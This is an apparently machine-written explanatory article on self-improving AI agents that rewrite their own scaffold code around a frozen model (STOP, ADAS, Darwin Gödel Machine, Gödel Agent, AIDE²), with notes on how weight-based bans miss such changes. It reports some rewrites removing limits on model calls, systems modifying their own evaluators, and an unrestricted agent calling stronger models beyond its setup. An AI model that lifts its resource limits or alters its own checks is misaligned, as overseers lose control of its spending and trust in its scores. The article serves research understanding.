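# AI agents that rewrite their own code while the model stays fixed, and what they mean for bans framed around weights

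## What can change in an AI agent when its model does not?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the continuation. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to what the developer wants, and the weights normally stay fixed after training stops. Everything else in the agent is ordinary software and text, including the instructions that precede each request, the tools the model can call, the stored notes, and the code that decides what happens next. Researchers call this part the scaffold, or harness. Since 2023, several groups have built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds and score better afterwards with the same weights.

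### A bug-fixing agent

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately simple agent that fixes software bugs, used as the seed (the starting agent) for a run of self-improvement. Its model gets a single prompt with the location of the faulty code, a description of the problem and the way to run the project's tests. One of the agent's two tools runs commands in a shell (a text interface for operating a computer), and the other displays and edits files. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold has to turn that text into action. When the model outputs a search command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model has edited the faulty file, run the tests and stopped.

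The seed agent's file editor can only show and replace whole files. To correct one line in a file of two thousand, the model has to write out all two thousand, and it could introduce a new mistake in any of them. If the editor gains a function that replaces a single passage, the agent may well fix bugs it could not fix before, even though the model's weights and its knowledge of programming are unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that edits its own code, made this change to itself.

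Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. What the agent does depends on both. When the model is fixed, or "frozen", θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, so only Σ can change from one version of the agent to the next.

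In scaffold rewriting, an AI system changes Σ and keeps the change for later use. Most systems that do this run the same loop. A designer model, which may or may not be the model that fixes the bugs, is given the current scaffold, often with logs of failed attempts, and proposes a change, such as the finer file editor. The system applies the change to a copy of the code to produce a new scaffold Σ′, then runs the new agent (θ, Σ′) on a set of tasks and counts how many it solves. A simple system keeps the new version if it scores higher than the old one and discards it otherwise. Others store most working versions in an archive and choose later versions to modify from there, since a low-scoring version may contain a part that is useful in one of its descendants.

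Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, call this pattern "evaluate-and-select" and note that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N full runs of an agent. To find out whether the loop needs task scores, they built a system that writes several changes independently, each starting from the same parent, then compares the resulting code and combines the parts that fit together. Automatic checks establish only that the program still works as a program. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a bug-fixing benchmark, this system raised the seed agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses task scores inside its loop, reached 86.7%, a difference of less than one task in 60. When they removed the automatic checks, performance collapsed. In this setting, at least, the loop could improve the agent without scoring candidates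 on tasks, but it still had to discard the broken ones.

### Thinking longer, rewriting the scaffold, retraining

Discussions of self-improving AI often conflate three things: spending more computation on an answer, rewriting the scaffold (the code around the model), and changing the weights. Suppose an agent does better when it writes five fixes for a bug and picks the best one. Writing the extra fixes uses more computation. If the agent edits its own code so that it always works this way, it has rewritten its scaffold. The weights change only if the model is then trained, for example on the fixes the agent picked.

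It could do so once, for one hard bug. This is test-time compute, extra computation at the moment of use, and it leaves θ and Σ unchanged for the next bug. In their survey, Ren and colleagues give a task's plans and working notes their own symbol, Xₜ, because the agent normally drops them when the task ends.

The agent could instead write the five-fixes routine into its control code. Every later bug then gets five attempts, so Σ has changed while θ has not. Or the developers could collect the winning fixes and train the model on them. A training algorithm works out how the error L on those examples varies with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces the error:

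θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

After enough such steps the model may produce a good fix on the first attempt, whatever scaffold it sits in.

One can tell the cases apart by ending the session, starting a new one and seeing what is different. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that edits its own code while it runs, and likens such editing to an "executable" version of test-time computing. The comparison fits the moment of editing, but in the paper's main experiments the agent revised itself on one set of questions, and the researchers then scored the finished version on another. Code that persists beyond the questions that prompted it is a change to Σ. A fair comparison also has to give the old scaffold the same budget as the new one. The five-fixes routine costs roughly five times as much per bug, so some of the gain may come from the spending alone.

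The two lasting kinds of change differ greatly in practice. Scaffold changes are usually quick to make and easy to undo, and people can read them because they consist of text and code. They are also cheap to try. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, note that their method, in which a model programs new agents, needs only paid access to someone else's model and no expensive hardware. Training needs access to the weights and a good deal of computing power. In principle, though, an agent with a shell could also change weights, by editing a training script and running it. Zhang and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine could one day do this, but they left it out of their experiments because training a model takes so much computation.

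### The Gödel machine, and why testing replaced proof

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out a design for a program that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it.

The machine's program, p, has a part that acts in the world and collects rewards, and a part that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever its builders know about the environment, and the goal, typically the expected sum of all future rewards. The search produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof, until some proof establishes that

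u(rewrite now) > u(leave p as it is)

where u is the utility, the quantity the machine is supposed to maximise. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of that inequality is the value of leaving p as it is and continuing to search, so it already includes any better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for an alternative. Relative to its axioms and initial search method, the machine cannot accept a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This is the core of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem.

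Some of the proofs are easy. For example, making a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast is worthwhile whatever the exact utilities are, as long as installing the faster version takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to pass over real improvements that cannot be proved worthwhile from its axioms, as well as those whose proofs are too long for its time and memory.

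A modern agent runs into difficulty much earlier. To prove that the finer file editor helps, it would need axioms describing how one particular θ, billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as rules, responds to a new tool on bugs that nobody has seen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool, which seems useful to a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool suits a different setup. They conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, so their machine runs a benchmark instead. The Gödel Agent also takes its name from the Gödel machine but does not require a proof.

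Testing changes instead of proving that they help has several drawbacks. A test score describes only the tasks in the test, while a proof would cover the machine's whole future. Language models also vary from run to run, so a useless change can score higher by luck. And a system that always builds on its current best version can get stuck, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a method between proof and ordinary testing. It separates the search for changes from their confirmation, and accepts a change only if the confirming test stays within an error budget fixed for the whole run. With a total budget of 5%, for instance, the first change might get 2.5% and the next 1.25%, with the share halving each time. If the assumptions of the tests hold, the chance of ever accepting a change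 that does not help stays below the total. The method requires more testing and rejects more good changes, and its guarantee covers only the objective that the test measures.

### How much of itself a system can edit

Systems that rewrite scaffolds differ in how far the rewriting reaches. In the simplest arrangement a fixed designer builds other agents. Yin and colleagues write this as

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

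where π is the agent's way of solving tasks, r its score, and I the procedure that turns an agent and its score into a new agent. I has no time index because it never changes. Automated Design of Agentic Systems works like this. In most of its experiments GPT-4 wrote the agents and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them, and although the designer saw a growing archive of earlier attempts, its own code stayed the same. Hu and colleagues left improving the designer to future work.

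The Darwin Gödel Machine removes the separate designer. One program fixes bugs and also edits its own code, so a better file editor helps it with both jobs. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the program cannot change one part of the improvement procedure, a handwritten step that reads the test results and produces the instruction for what to improve next. This does little harm when the tasks are coding tasks, because skill at them carries over to self-editing. Getting better at writing poetry, by contrast, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

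An agent can also edit the code that does the editing. The formula for the Gödel Agent is

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

with g for the goal. The procedure I now has a time index and appears among its own inputs, so each round can change how the next round works. The Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2023 program for improving other programs, had already made itself the thing to improve. The hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues put a task-solving part and an agent-modifying part into one program and open both to change. In their main experiments the scoring and the choice of parents from the archive stayed fixed, as did the weights. Some 2026 systems go on to open the scoring as well: Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents.

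Recursive self-improvement here means improvement that also makes a system better at producing further improvements. A system that is allowed to edit its improver may rewrite it many times without achieving this. Zhang and colleagues make the distinction using a scheme that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and brings diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. They classify virtually all current systems as weak, and in July 2026 they knew of no deployed system that had convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

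### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in this work. SWE-bench Verified consists of tasks from real Python projects, such as bug reports, that people have screened for solvability. A solution may need edits in several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and mostly involves writing a solution from scratch in a single file. Its public leaderboard allows a second attempt after feedback from the tests, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are based on one attempt, so the two are not comparable. MGSM contains mathematics problems in many languages. DROP has questions about a passage of text that require steps such as counting or comparing, and its F1 score gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the reference answer. MGSM and DROP each pose a question and expect a single answer, with no files to search and no shell, so they exercise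 much less of a scaffold than the coding tasks do.

The early scores on all four came from models that newer models have long since surpassed. By November 2026, Ren and colleagues were running their evolution experiments on SWE-bench Pro and using SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot to check whether the gains carried over.

A weight-based rule is a ban or threshold that applies when someone trains a model or changes its weights. Because such a rule depends only on θ, an agent can propose, test and keep changes to Σ without triggering it.

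## Can a program that improves other programs improve itself?

When the model is fixed, finding a good scaffold for it is an optimisation problem, so a program that uses a language model to improve other programs should also be able to work on its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* by letting such a program rewrite itself for several rounds using GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The final version of the paper (2024) adds two simpler methods for comparison and a third model.

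### Improvers and how to score them

In STOP, a task consists of a starting program s and a utility u, a function that runs a program and returns a score. An improver I is a program that takes both, plus access to the language model L, and returns a new program:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Ideally the new program, s′, scores much higher on the utility function u than the original program, s. The improver can call the utility function to score a program. It can also paste the function's source code into a prompt, so that the prompt includes the scoring rule and any time limits. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code with a plain English description, GPT-4 produced non-trivial improvements less often.

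To score an improver, STOP runs it on a set D of tasks and averages the scores of the programs it returns. This average is the meta-utility:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks (u, s) in D

An improver is itself a program, and û gives it a score. Together they make up one more task, which an improver can take on like any other. Each improver produces the next one this way:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

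Iₜ₋₁ appears twice on the right side of the equation, first as the program that does the rewriting and then as the code it rewrites. So from the second round on, the program doing the rewriting is code that the model wrote.

The meta-utility û measures how well an improver handles ordinary programs, while the loop needs one that is good at improving improvers. STOP relies on improvers that are good at the first also being good at the second. The paper's appendix defines the second ability directly, using a coin that lands heads with probability λ to keep the definition from being circular. On heads, the program runs on an ordinary task and its score is recorded. On tails, the program improves itself, and the coin is tossed again for the result. The process ends after 1/λ uses on average, so the score is well defined. Computing this score takes more work than computing û, and STOP uses û instead.

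### One round with the seed improver

The seed improver, I₀, is a short, human-written Python function. It puts a program and the source code of its utility into a prompt, tells the model that it is an expert in optimising algorithms, and asks for an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial". It requests several answers at once, extracts the code from each, scores them all and returns the best.

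In the first round, the program in the prompt is the seed's own code and the utility is û. The description of û published by Zelikman and colleagues allows 37 calls to û and gives each candidate improver six calls to the model, with up to six answers per call. Suppose GPT-4 returns six new versions of the seed. One might keep a list of its three best results, and another might call the model several times with different settings. STOP runs each version five times on an ordinary task. Each run makes new calls to GPT-4, because the candidate has to improve the task's starting program before STOP can score the result. The version with the highest average score becomes I₁. In the second round, I₁'s code goes into the prompt and I₁ also controls the search, so if it calls the model in several stages, the second round does too.

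The seed chooses only among the new versions. If all six are worse than the original, it still returns one of them, and the next round starts from there. Schmidhuber's machine could not do this, since it needed a proof before each change. Zelikman and colleagues note as a limitation that any attempt may lower performance and lead to further decline. Each round is also expensive, at about 3,000 calls to GPT-4 in the main experiment, but the researchers treat this as a one-off cost of finding an improver that people can then use cheaply on many tasks.

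### Learning parity with noise

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, and a hidden rule picks out some of the ten positions. The label records whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but a few labels are wrong. A program has to predict the labels of 20 new strings from 100 labelled examples, and guessing gets about 50% right. Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, would solve the puzzle quickly if every label were correct. Computer scientists believe the wrong labels make it intractable for long strings, but ten bits allow only 1,024 possible rules, and a fast program can check them all.

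The utility was a program's average accuracy on 20 instances of the puzzle. Because GPT-4's answers vary, D contained five copies of this task. The researchers ran the whole process five times independently and tested the improvers on 50 instances not used during the improvement. The average test score across runs rose from the seed's 61% over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The score could still fall in a single run, partly by chance and partly because an improver that is better at improving parity programs is not necessarily better at rewriting itself.

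Two simpler methods, each run ten times, put the gain in context. The first, a "chain-of-thought" baseline, asks the model for one improvement and accepts it without scoring it. It reached 57.7% when the code ran without errors and 49.6% with the errors counted. The second, a greedy loop, makes every call it is allowed, keeps the best answer, and repeats from there until the budget runs out. It reached 64.2%.

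The greedy loop is a more useful comparison than the seed, because the seed makes only one call to the model when its budget allows more. A rewrite can therefore gain just by using the remaining calls. The greedy loop, which anyone could write by hand, gains about three points this way, so only the part of STOP's gain above 64.2% can be credited to a better search method.

GPT-4 could not have deliberately written parity-specific tricks into the improver, because its prompts during self-improvement contained only placeholders where the task would go. But the selection used parity scores, so the winning improver might still have been better suited to parity than to other tasks.

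### Transfer to other tasks

Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers after four rounds, without changing it further, on five tasks it had not been selected for.

| Task | What a program must do | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | Build a string at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
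| Quadratic assignment (modified) | Assign 15 facilities to 15 locations, given flows, distances and preferences | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT | Set 50 variables to true or false so that 200 conditions hold | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | Split a network in two so that the links between the halves weigh as much as possible | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | Find the hidden rule from correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

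The improved version outscored the seed on all five tasks, but by very different amounts. On 3SAT it more than tripled the seed's score. On quadratic assignment it added a point and a half to the score, but the starting program, written by GPT-4, already used a respectable search method. The starting program for parity guessed at random, which left far more room for improvement.

In the code printed in the paper, this improver asks GPT-4 for improvements at three temperatures (settings that control how much a model's answers vary) and returns the best answer overall. It draws a batch of candidates at each temperature, starting from the original program each time, while the seed draws only one batch. This is a real change to the scaffold, and it carried over to new tasks, but much of the benefit may come from the extra attempts. The transfer comparison has no greedy loop with the same budget,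 which would have helped to separate the effect of the extra attempts from that of the new design.

The appendix also proves a bound on how far û can mislead. Take n tasks at random from some distribution, and consider every improver of at most l characters, written in an alphabet of a characters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score of each improver on those n tasks lies within ε of its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution, where

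ε = √((l ln a + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The bound is looser for longer programs, because there are more of them and one may do well by luck. For an improver of 1,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 and δ = 5%, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 460,000 tasks, and the experiment used five copies of a single task. So the evidence for transfer comes from the table, and the theorem adds little at this scale.

### What GPT-4 wrote

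The rewrites often applied well-known search methods from computer science to language model calls. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best programs found so far and has the model improve each one. Researchers published a similar scaffold, Tree of Thoughts, after this GPT-4 version's training data ended in September 2021.

GPT-4 also often wrote genetic algorithms, which combine parts of two programs, make small random changes called mutations, and keep the offspring that score best. Many versions mutated programs by replacing random characters, which nearly always breaks code. The workable ones had the language model do the combining and mutating.

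Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end. If a new program scores Δ lower than the current one, the method accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts high and falls over time. The chance of accepting a drop of 0.1 therefore falls from 90% at T = 1 to about 14% at T = 0.05.

Another strategy improved a program one function at a time. Say a program has five independent functions and the model gets each right half the time. If it writes the whole program six times, the chance that at least one version is entirely correct is about 17%. If it writes each function six times, and there is a way of telling which versions work, the chance of getting all five right is about 92%.

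GPT-4 coded all of these strategies, but not all of them were selected. Some rewrites removed the limits on model calls, and a faulty early utility function returned an accuracy of over 1,000%.

A complicated strategy could also do less than it seemed to. One improver in the paper, shown after ten rounds, keeps the three best programs, switches between cautious and adventurous sampling, and stops when progress stalls. But its code writes the prompt once, before the loop begins, so GPT-4 receives the original program every time and never any of the three best. The saved programs affect how many answers the improver requests and which ones it keeps, but the search does not build on them as beam search would.

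The changes also tended to get smaller. Zelikman and colleagues report that later rounds mostly refined an existing idea, for instance by storing scores to avoid computing them twice or by adding to a list of hints. There were exceptions, such as the switch between the two kinds of sampling, which came only in the seventh round of the ten-round example.

### Weaker models got worse

With GPT-3.5, the average score fell as the rounds went on. Only three of 25 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%. The seed did not cause the decline, since it scored 65% with GPT-3.5, higher than with GPT-4. GPT-4 more often wrote ambitious parity programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

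GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its rewrites replaced pieces of text at random, with a small chance for each line. If that chance is 1%, a ten-line parity program stays unchanged 90% of the time, but a sixty-line improver only 55% of the time. A strategy like this can look harmless on the task and still break the improver when the improver applies it to itself. In other runs, most candidates were harmful, and the highest-scoring one accidentally returned its input unchanged. Once it became the improver, every later round returned the same code.

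With Mixtral, an openly available model, performance declined more slowly. Mixtral was poor at improving the parity programs, but many of its changes to the improver, such as rewording the prompt or adding documentation, did little damage. Based on the GPT-3.5 results, Zelikman and colleagues thought it unlikely that STOP would work consistently with any open model of the time. They left open the possibility that a better scaffold and a larger budget could make up for a weaker model.

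There is newer evidence for such a threshold, though in reasoning rather than scaffold rewriting. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studies models that try to improve using their own feedback. A model with one billion weights often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones, while models with 12 billion or more made better use of the feedback. Other studies have found gains in models with as few as 1.5 billion weights, so the threshold probably depends on the task and model family. For STOP, it seems to matter most whether the model's typical edit to the improver helps or harms, since each round builds on the one before.

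### Why its creators called it "not full" self-improvement

Zelikman and colleagues write that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement" because it refines only the code that calls the language model, while the model itself stays the same. They trace the older idea of a system that could refine every part of itself to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s and to Schmidhuber. They also did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand, and gave this as a reason to believe that publishing the method would not help people misuse AI.

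Yet they conclude that self-optimising language models do not need to change their weights. The two statements are consistent because the agent as a whole can improve even though the model never does. They therefore warn that anyone who tests a model only with a weak scaffold may misjudge what it can do. They also note that developers had begun to sell access to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so a later version of the loop could change the weights too.

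Usage has since moved away from their disclaimer. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that by October 2026, people working on software agents were using "recursive self-improvement" for loops that change the code around a frozen model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) also places STOP among fixed-model systems and predicts that the model will limit their gains.

If recursive self-improvement means getting better at improving, fixed weights do not by themselves rule it out. Showing that it has happened requires giving an early and a late version of the improver the same code to rewrite and comparing the results. STOP's scores on parity and the other puzzles are only indirect evidence, as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge.

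*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to that test. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does AI research tasks such as training models. Every version of the agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, so none can win just by spending more, as a STOP improver could. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best version so far on data hidden from the agent. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also beat the starting one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

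In that run, however, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Each accepted version became the next code to edit, but it never took over the editing itself, as it would have done in STOP. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the discovered agents in charge of the rewriting, it also produced improvements that passed the test. But the results were noisy and more runs were too expensive, so they could not establish whether it was a better improver than the human-built agent.

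## What changes when an agent redesigns itself instead of being redesigned?

Two systems from 2024 help show how much it matters whether a system can edit the code that improves it, because their creators tested them on the same four benchmarks with the same two models. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), the designer's code never changes, while the Gödel Agent can also rewrite the code that does the rewriting. The benchmarks are MGSM (mathematics), DROP (reading), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry).

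### A fixed designer with a growing archive

Hu and colleagues named a field of research ADAS. Any ADAS method needs a search space (the agents it can express), a search algorithm, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. Many earlier methods searched only over prompts, so they could never find an agent with a different sequence of steps. Hu and colleagues search over Python programs, which in principle include every possible agent. They supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles routine work, such as sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply, so the designer only has to write one function that takes a question and returns an answer.

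Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, works as follows:

1. The archive starts with a handful of hand-designed agents and their scores. One asks the model to reason step by step (chain of thought), another takes the most common of five such answers, and another stages a debate between several copies of the model.
2. The designer model receives the whole archive and a description of the task. It writes down its reasoning, a name and the code for a new agent. The prompt asks for designs that are "interestingly new" as well as high-scoring.
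3. The designer reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is too similar to an earlier one, and looks for bugs. In the second it checks the code against a list of common mistakes that the researchers put in the prompt.
4. The system runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer gets the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times.
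5. The agent enters the archive with its score, and the next round begins at step 2.

The search ran for 25 rounds on a set of logic puzzles and 30 rounds on each of the four benchmarks. It kept weak agents in the archive as a source of ideas, whereas STOP kept only the highest-scoring version in each round.

The puzzle run illustrates this. Each puzzle, taken from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Hu and colleagues chose puzzles with grids no larger than five by five and had the agents write the rule as a program, so that an agent could test it on the example pairs. In round 3, the designer wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. It introduced feedback from several sources in round 5, specialist reviewers in round 11 and simulated human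 comments in round 12. The first agents to use these ideas did not score well, but the best agent of the run combined them.

That agent asks GPT-3.5 for five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. It then has GPT-3.5 comment on each of these as a human reviewer, an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a simplicity expert. It revises each program three times and passes the three best to a final call.

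Like some of STOP's rewrites, the printed code does less than it seems to. To remove repetition from the comments, it splits them into single words and puts the words in a Python set, which drops duplicates but also loses the order, so GPT-3.5 gets a jumble of words instead of the comments. Hu and colleagues count the readability of code as a safety advantage over other ways of representing agents. That holds only if someone reads the code itself, because the designer gave this agent a misleading name that refers to "structured feedback".

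The agent solved 13.7% of the puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. Extra attempts may explain much of the difference, because the agent can make 41 calls to the model per puzzle, while the hand-designed agent generates five answers and combines them.

It is also unclear how much the full archive helps. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reports that showing the designer every earlier agent, as Meta Agent Search does, produced worse agents than generating designs in parallel. Showing it only high-scoring agents from the archive worked better than either.

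### Gains and transfer

GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4 from May 2024, designed the agents, which ran on GPT-3.5 to keep costs down. For most benchmarks, the search used 128 validation questions and the final test used 800 others. For GPQA, a smaller benchmark, the search used 32 and the final test used 166.

The largest gains came on MGSM, where the best new agent answered 53.4% of questions correctly and the best hand-designed one answered 39.0%, and on DROP, where the F1 scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The gains were 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.0 on GPQA, where each score had a margin of error of about three points.

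Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 already knew enough for the mathematics and reading questions but made slips that a good scaffold could catch. On the harder science questions, it may have lacked the knowledge. This difference would matter for a scaffold that uses voting. Suppose an agent draws five answers from the model and accepts one only if it appears at least three times. If the model is right 60% of the time on a question, the agent accepts the correct answer 68% of the time, but if the model is right 30% of the time, that falls to 16%.

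The agents found on MGSM also worked on some other tasks without further changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, the best one scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On a harder variant, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. On DROP, the best transferred agent scored 71.9, which was higher than any hand-designed agent but lower than the 79.4 scored by the agent designed for DROP. On MMLU, the advantage shrank to about one point, and on GPQA, all three transferred agents scored below the best hand-designed one.

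Hu and colleagues also took three ARC agents that had done well with GPT-3.5 and ran them with other models. With GPT-4o, the best of the three solved 37.0% of the puzzles, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-designed agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 48.3% and 39.3%, but the other two agents did about as well as the best hand-designed one. The test was not fully held out, because the researchers had picked the three agents by their scores on the same 60 puzzles.

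The agent that worked best with the stronger models had ranked third with GPT-3.5. It uses simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 needed more elaborate feedback because it was worse at judging and refining answers. If so, a search that tests candidates on a weak model will not always find the best scaffold for a strong one.

### An agent that edits its running code

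In Meta Agent Search, a better agent never helps design the next one. Yin and colleagues built the Gödel Agent to remove that limit. It starts with a policy π₀ for solving tasks and a learning algorithm I₀ for improving the policy, and each round can change both. I₀ has two functions. The decision function, f₀, sends the agent's code, score and goal to a language model, which returns a list of actions. The action function, o₀, carries them out.

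The agent has four essential actions. It can read its current code, run its solver on the validation questions to get a score, replace any part of its code, and call the decision function again to begin another round. The code it replaces can include the decision and action functions as well as the solver.

The agent makes these changes in working memory, without editing a file or restarting. In a running Python program, a function's name points to a piece of code, and the program can make the name point to different code, which programmers call monkey patching. The next call to the function runs the new code.

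A loop already running, however, would continue with its old instructions. Yin and colleagues therefore have the main function call itself to start each round, so that every round uses the latest code, including the latest rewriting code. This also means that an agent that breaks its rewriting code may be unable to repair itself.

People still influenced the search, although Yin and colleagues present the agent as free of human-designed constraints. In the goal prompt, the researchers suggested techniques to explore, such as debate between models and assigning roles, both among the hand-designed agents in the comparison. They also supplied four extra tools. Removing error handling lowered the MGSM score from 64.2% to 49.4%, and removing the step for thinking before acting lowered it to 50.8%. Removing the tools for running code and for calling a language model lowered it by less (7.1 and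 3.8 points), because the agent could write those functions itself.

### Did self-redesign make the difference?

Each run started from a chain-of-thought solver and lasted at most 30 rounds. Yin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to answer all the test questions so that the comparison with Meta Agent Search would be fair. The table also includes a version of Meta Agent Search that Hu and colleagues started with an empty archive.

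| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 39.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 69.6% | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| GPQA | 31.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 34.9% |

The Gödel Agent beat the standard Meta Agent Search by about 11 points on MGSM and by 1.5 points or less on the other benchmarks, and a search cost $15 instead of $300. But Meta Agent Search did even better on MGSM when it started with an empty archive, although its designer was still fixed. Hu and colleagues think that without ready-made examples the search explored more varied ways of reasoning. The Gödel Agent also starts with only one simple solver, so its lead on MGSM may have more to do with its starting point than with its ability to edit its own learning algorithm.

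The best MGSM solver that the Gödel Agent found is a short program that prompts GPT-3.5 for five answers and returns the most common one. The prompt instructs the model to explain each step, verify it and give an integer. One of the hand-designed agents also combines five answers, but it scored 28.2%, which is 36 points lower. Yin and colleagues took that score from Hu and colleagues, whose agents ran in a different framework. The gap therefore probably comes from something other than the voting, such as the wording of the prompt or how the program parses the answers.

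An example in the appendix supports this explanation. A solver that called the model once and told it the answer must be an integer got 45% of the validation questions right. The hand-designed chain-of-thought agent, also with one call, got 28.0% of the test questions right. The question sets differ, but if small details of a prompt can change accuracy this much, some of the apparent self-improvement may just make up for weak baselines.

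Some of the other winning solvers contain steps that are very unlikely to have helped. The MMLU solver gives GPT-3.5 a few worked examples, one of which is a placeholder in dummy Latin with the answer A. The GPQA solver takes a vote among five answers but sets the temperature to zero, which makes the five answers nearly identical.

### Most runs got worse before they got better

Yin and colleagues also ran the Gödel Agent 100 times on MGSM to test how reliable the process was. The score dropped temporarily in 92% of the runs. In 4%, the run ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own rewriting code, and 14% finished with a solver worse than the one they started with. At that rate, someone who runs the process six times, as the researchers did for each benchmark, should expect about one failure.

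The agent often found out that a change was bad only after making it, but it usually recovered by changing direction or going back to an earlier version. Feedback seems to have mattered, since 30 independent samples with the same starting prompts stayed at around 30%.

The paper includes part of one MGSM run, which shows some of the detours the agent took. By round 6, the agent had replaced the language model in its solver with a short program that picked out the numbers in a question and chose what to do with them by looking for words such as "total" or "less". The keywords were all English, although MGSM is a multilingual test, and the program answered zero if it found none of them. By round 14, the solver was calling GPT-3.5 again, with a list of examples that had answers but no questions. In round 20, the agent added a comment about a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline", a phrase with no evident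 meaning.

### Calling a stronger model

The scores so far come from a restricted version of the Gödel Agent, in which only GPT-3.5 could answer the questions. An unrestricted version scored far higher, and Yin and colleagues found that this was mainly because it had begun to call more powerful models, such as GPT-4o, on some of the tasks. The last column of the next table gives the scores of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with a simple prompt, as reported in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's published testing code.

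| Benchmark | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, unrestricted | GPT-4o with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 64.2% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| DROP (F1) | 80.9 | 90.5 | 83.7 |
| MMLU | 70.9% | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| GPQA | 34.9% | 55.7% | 49.9% |

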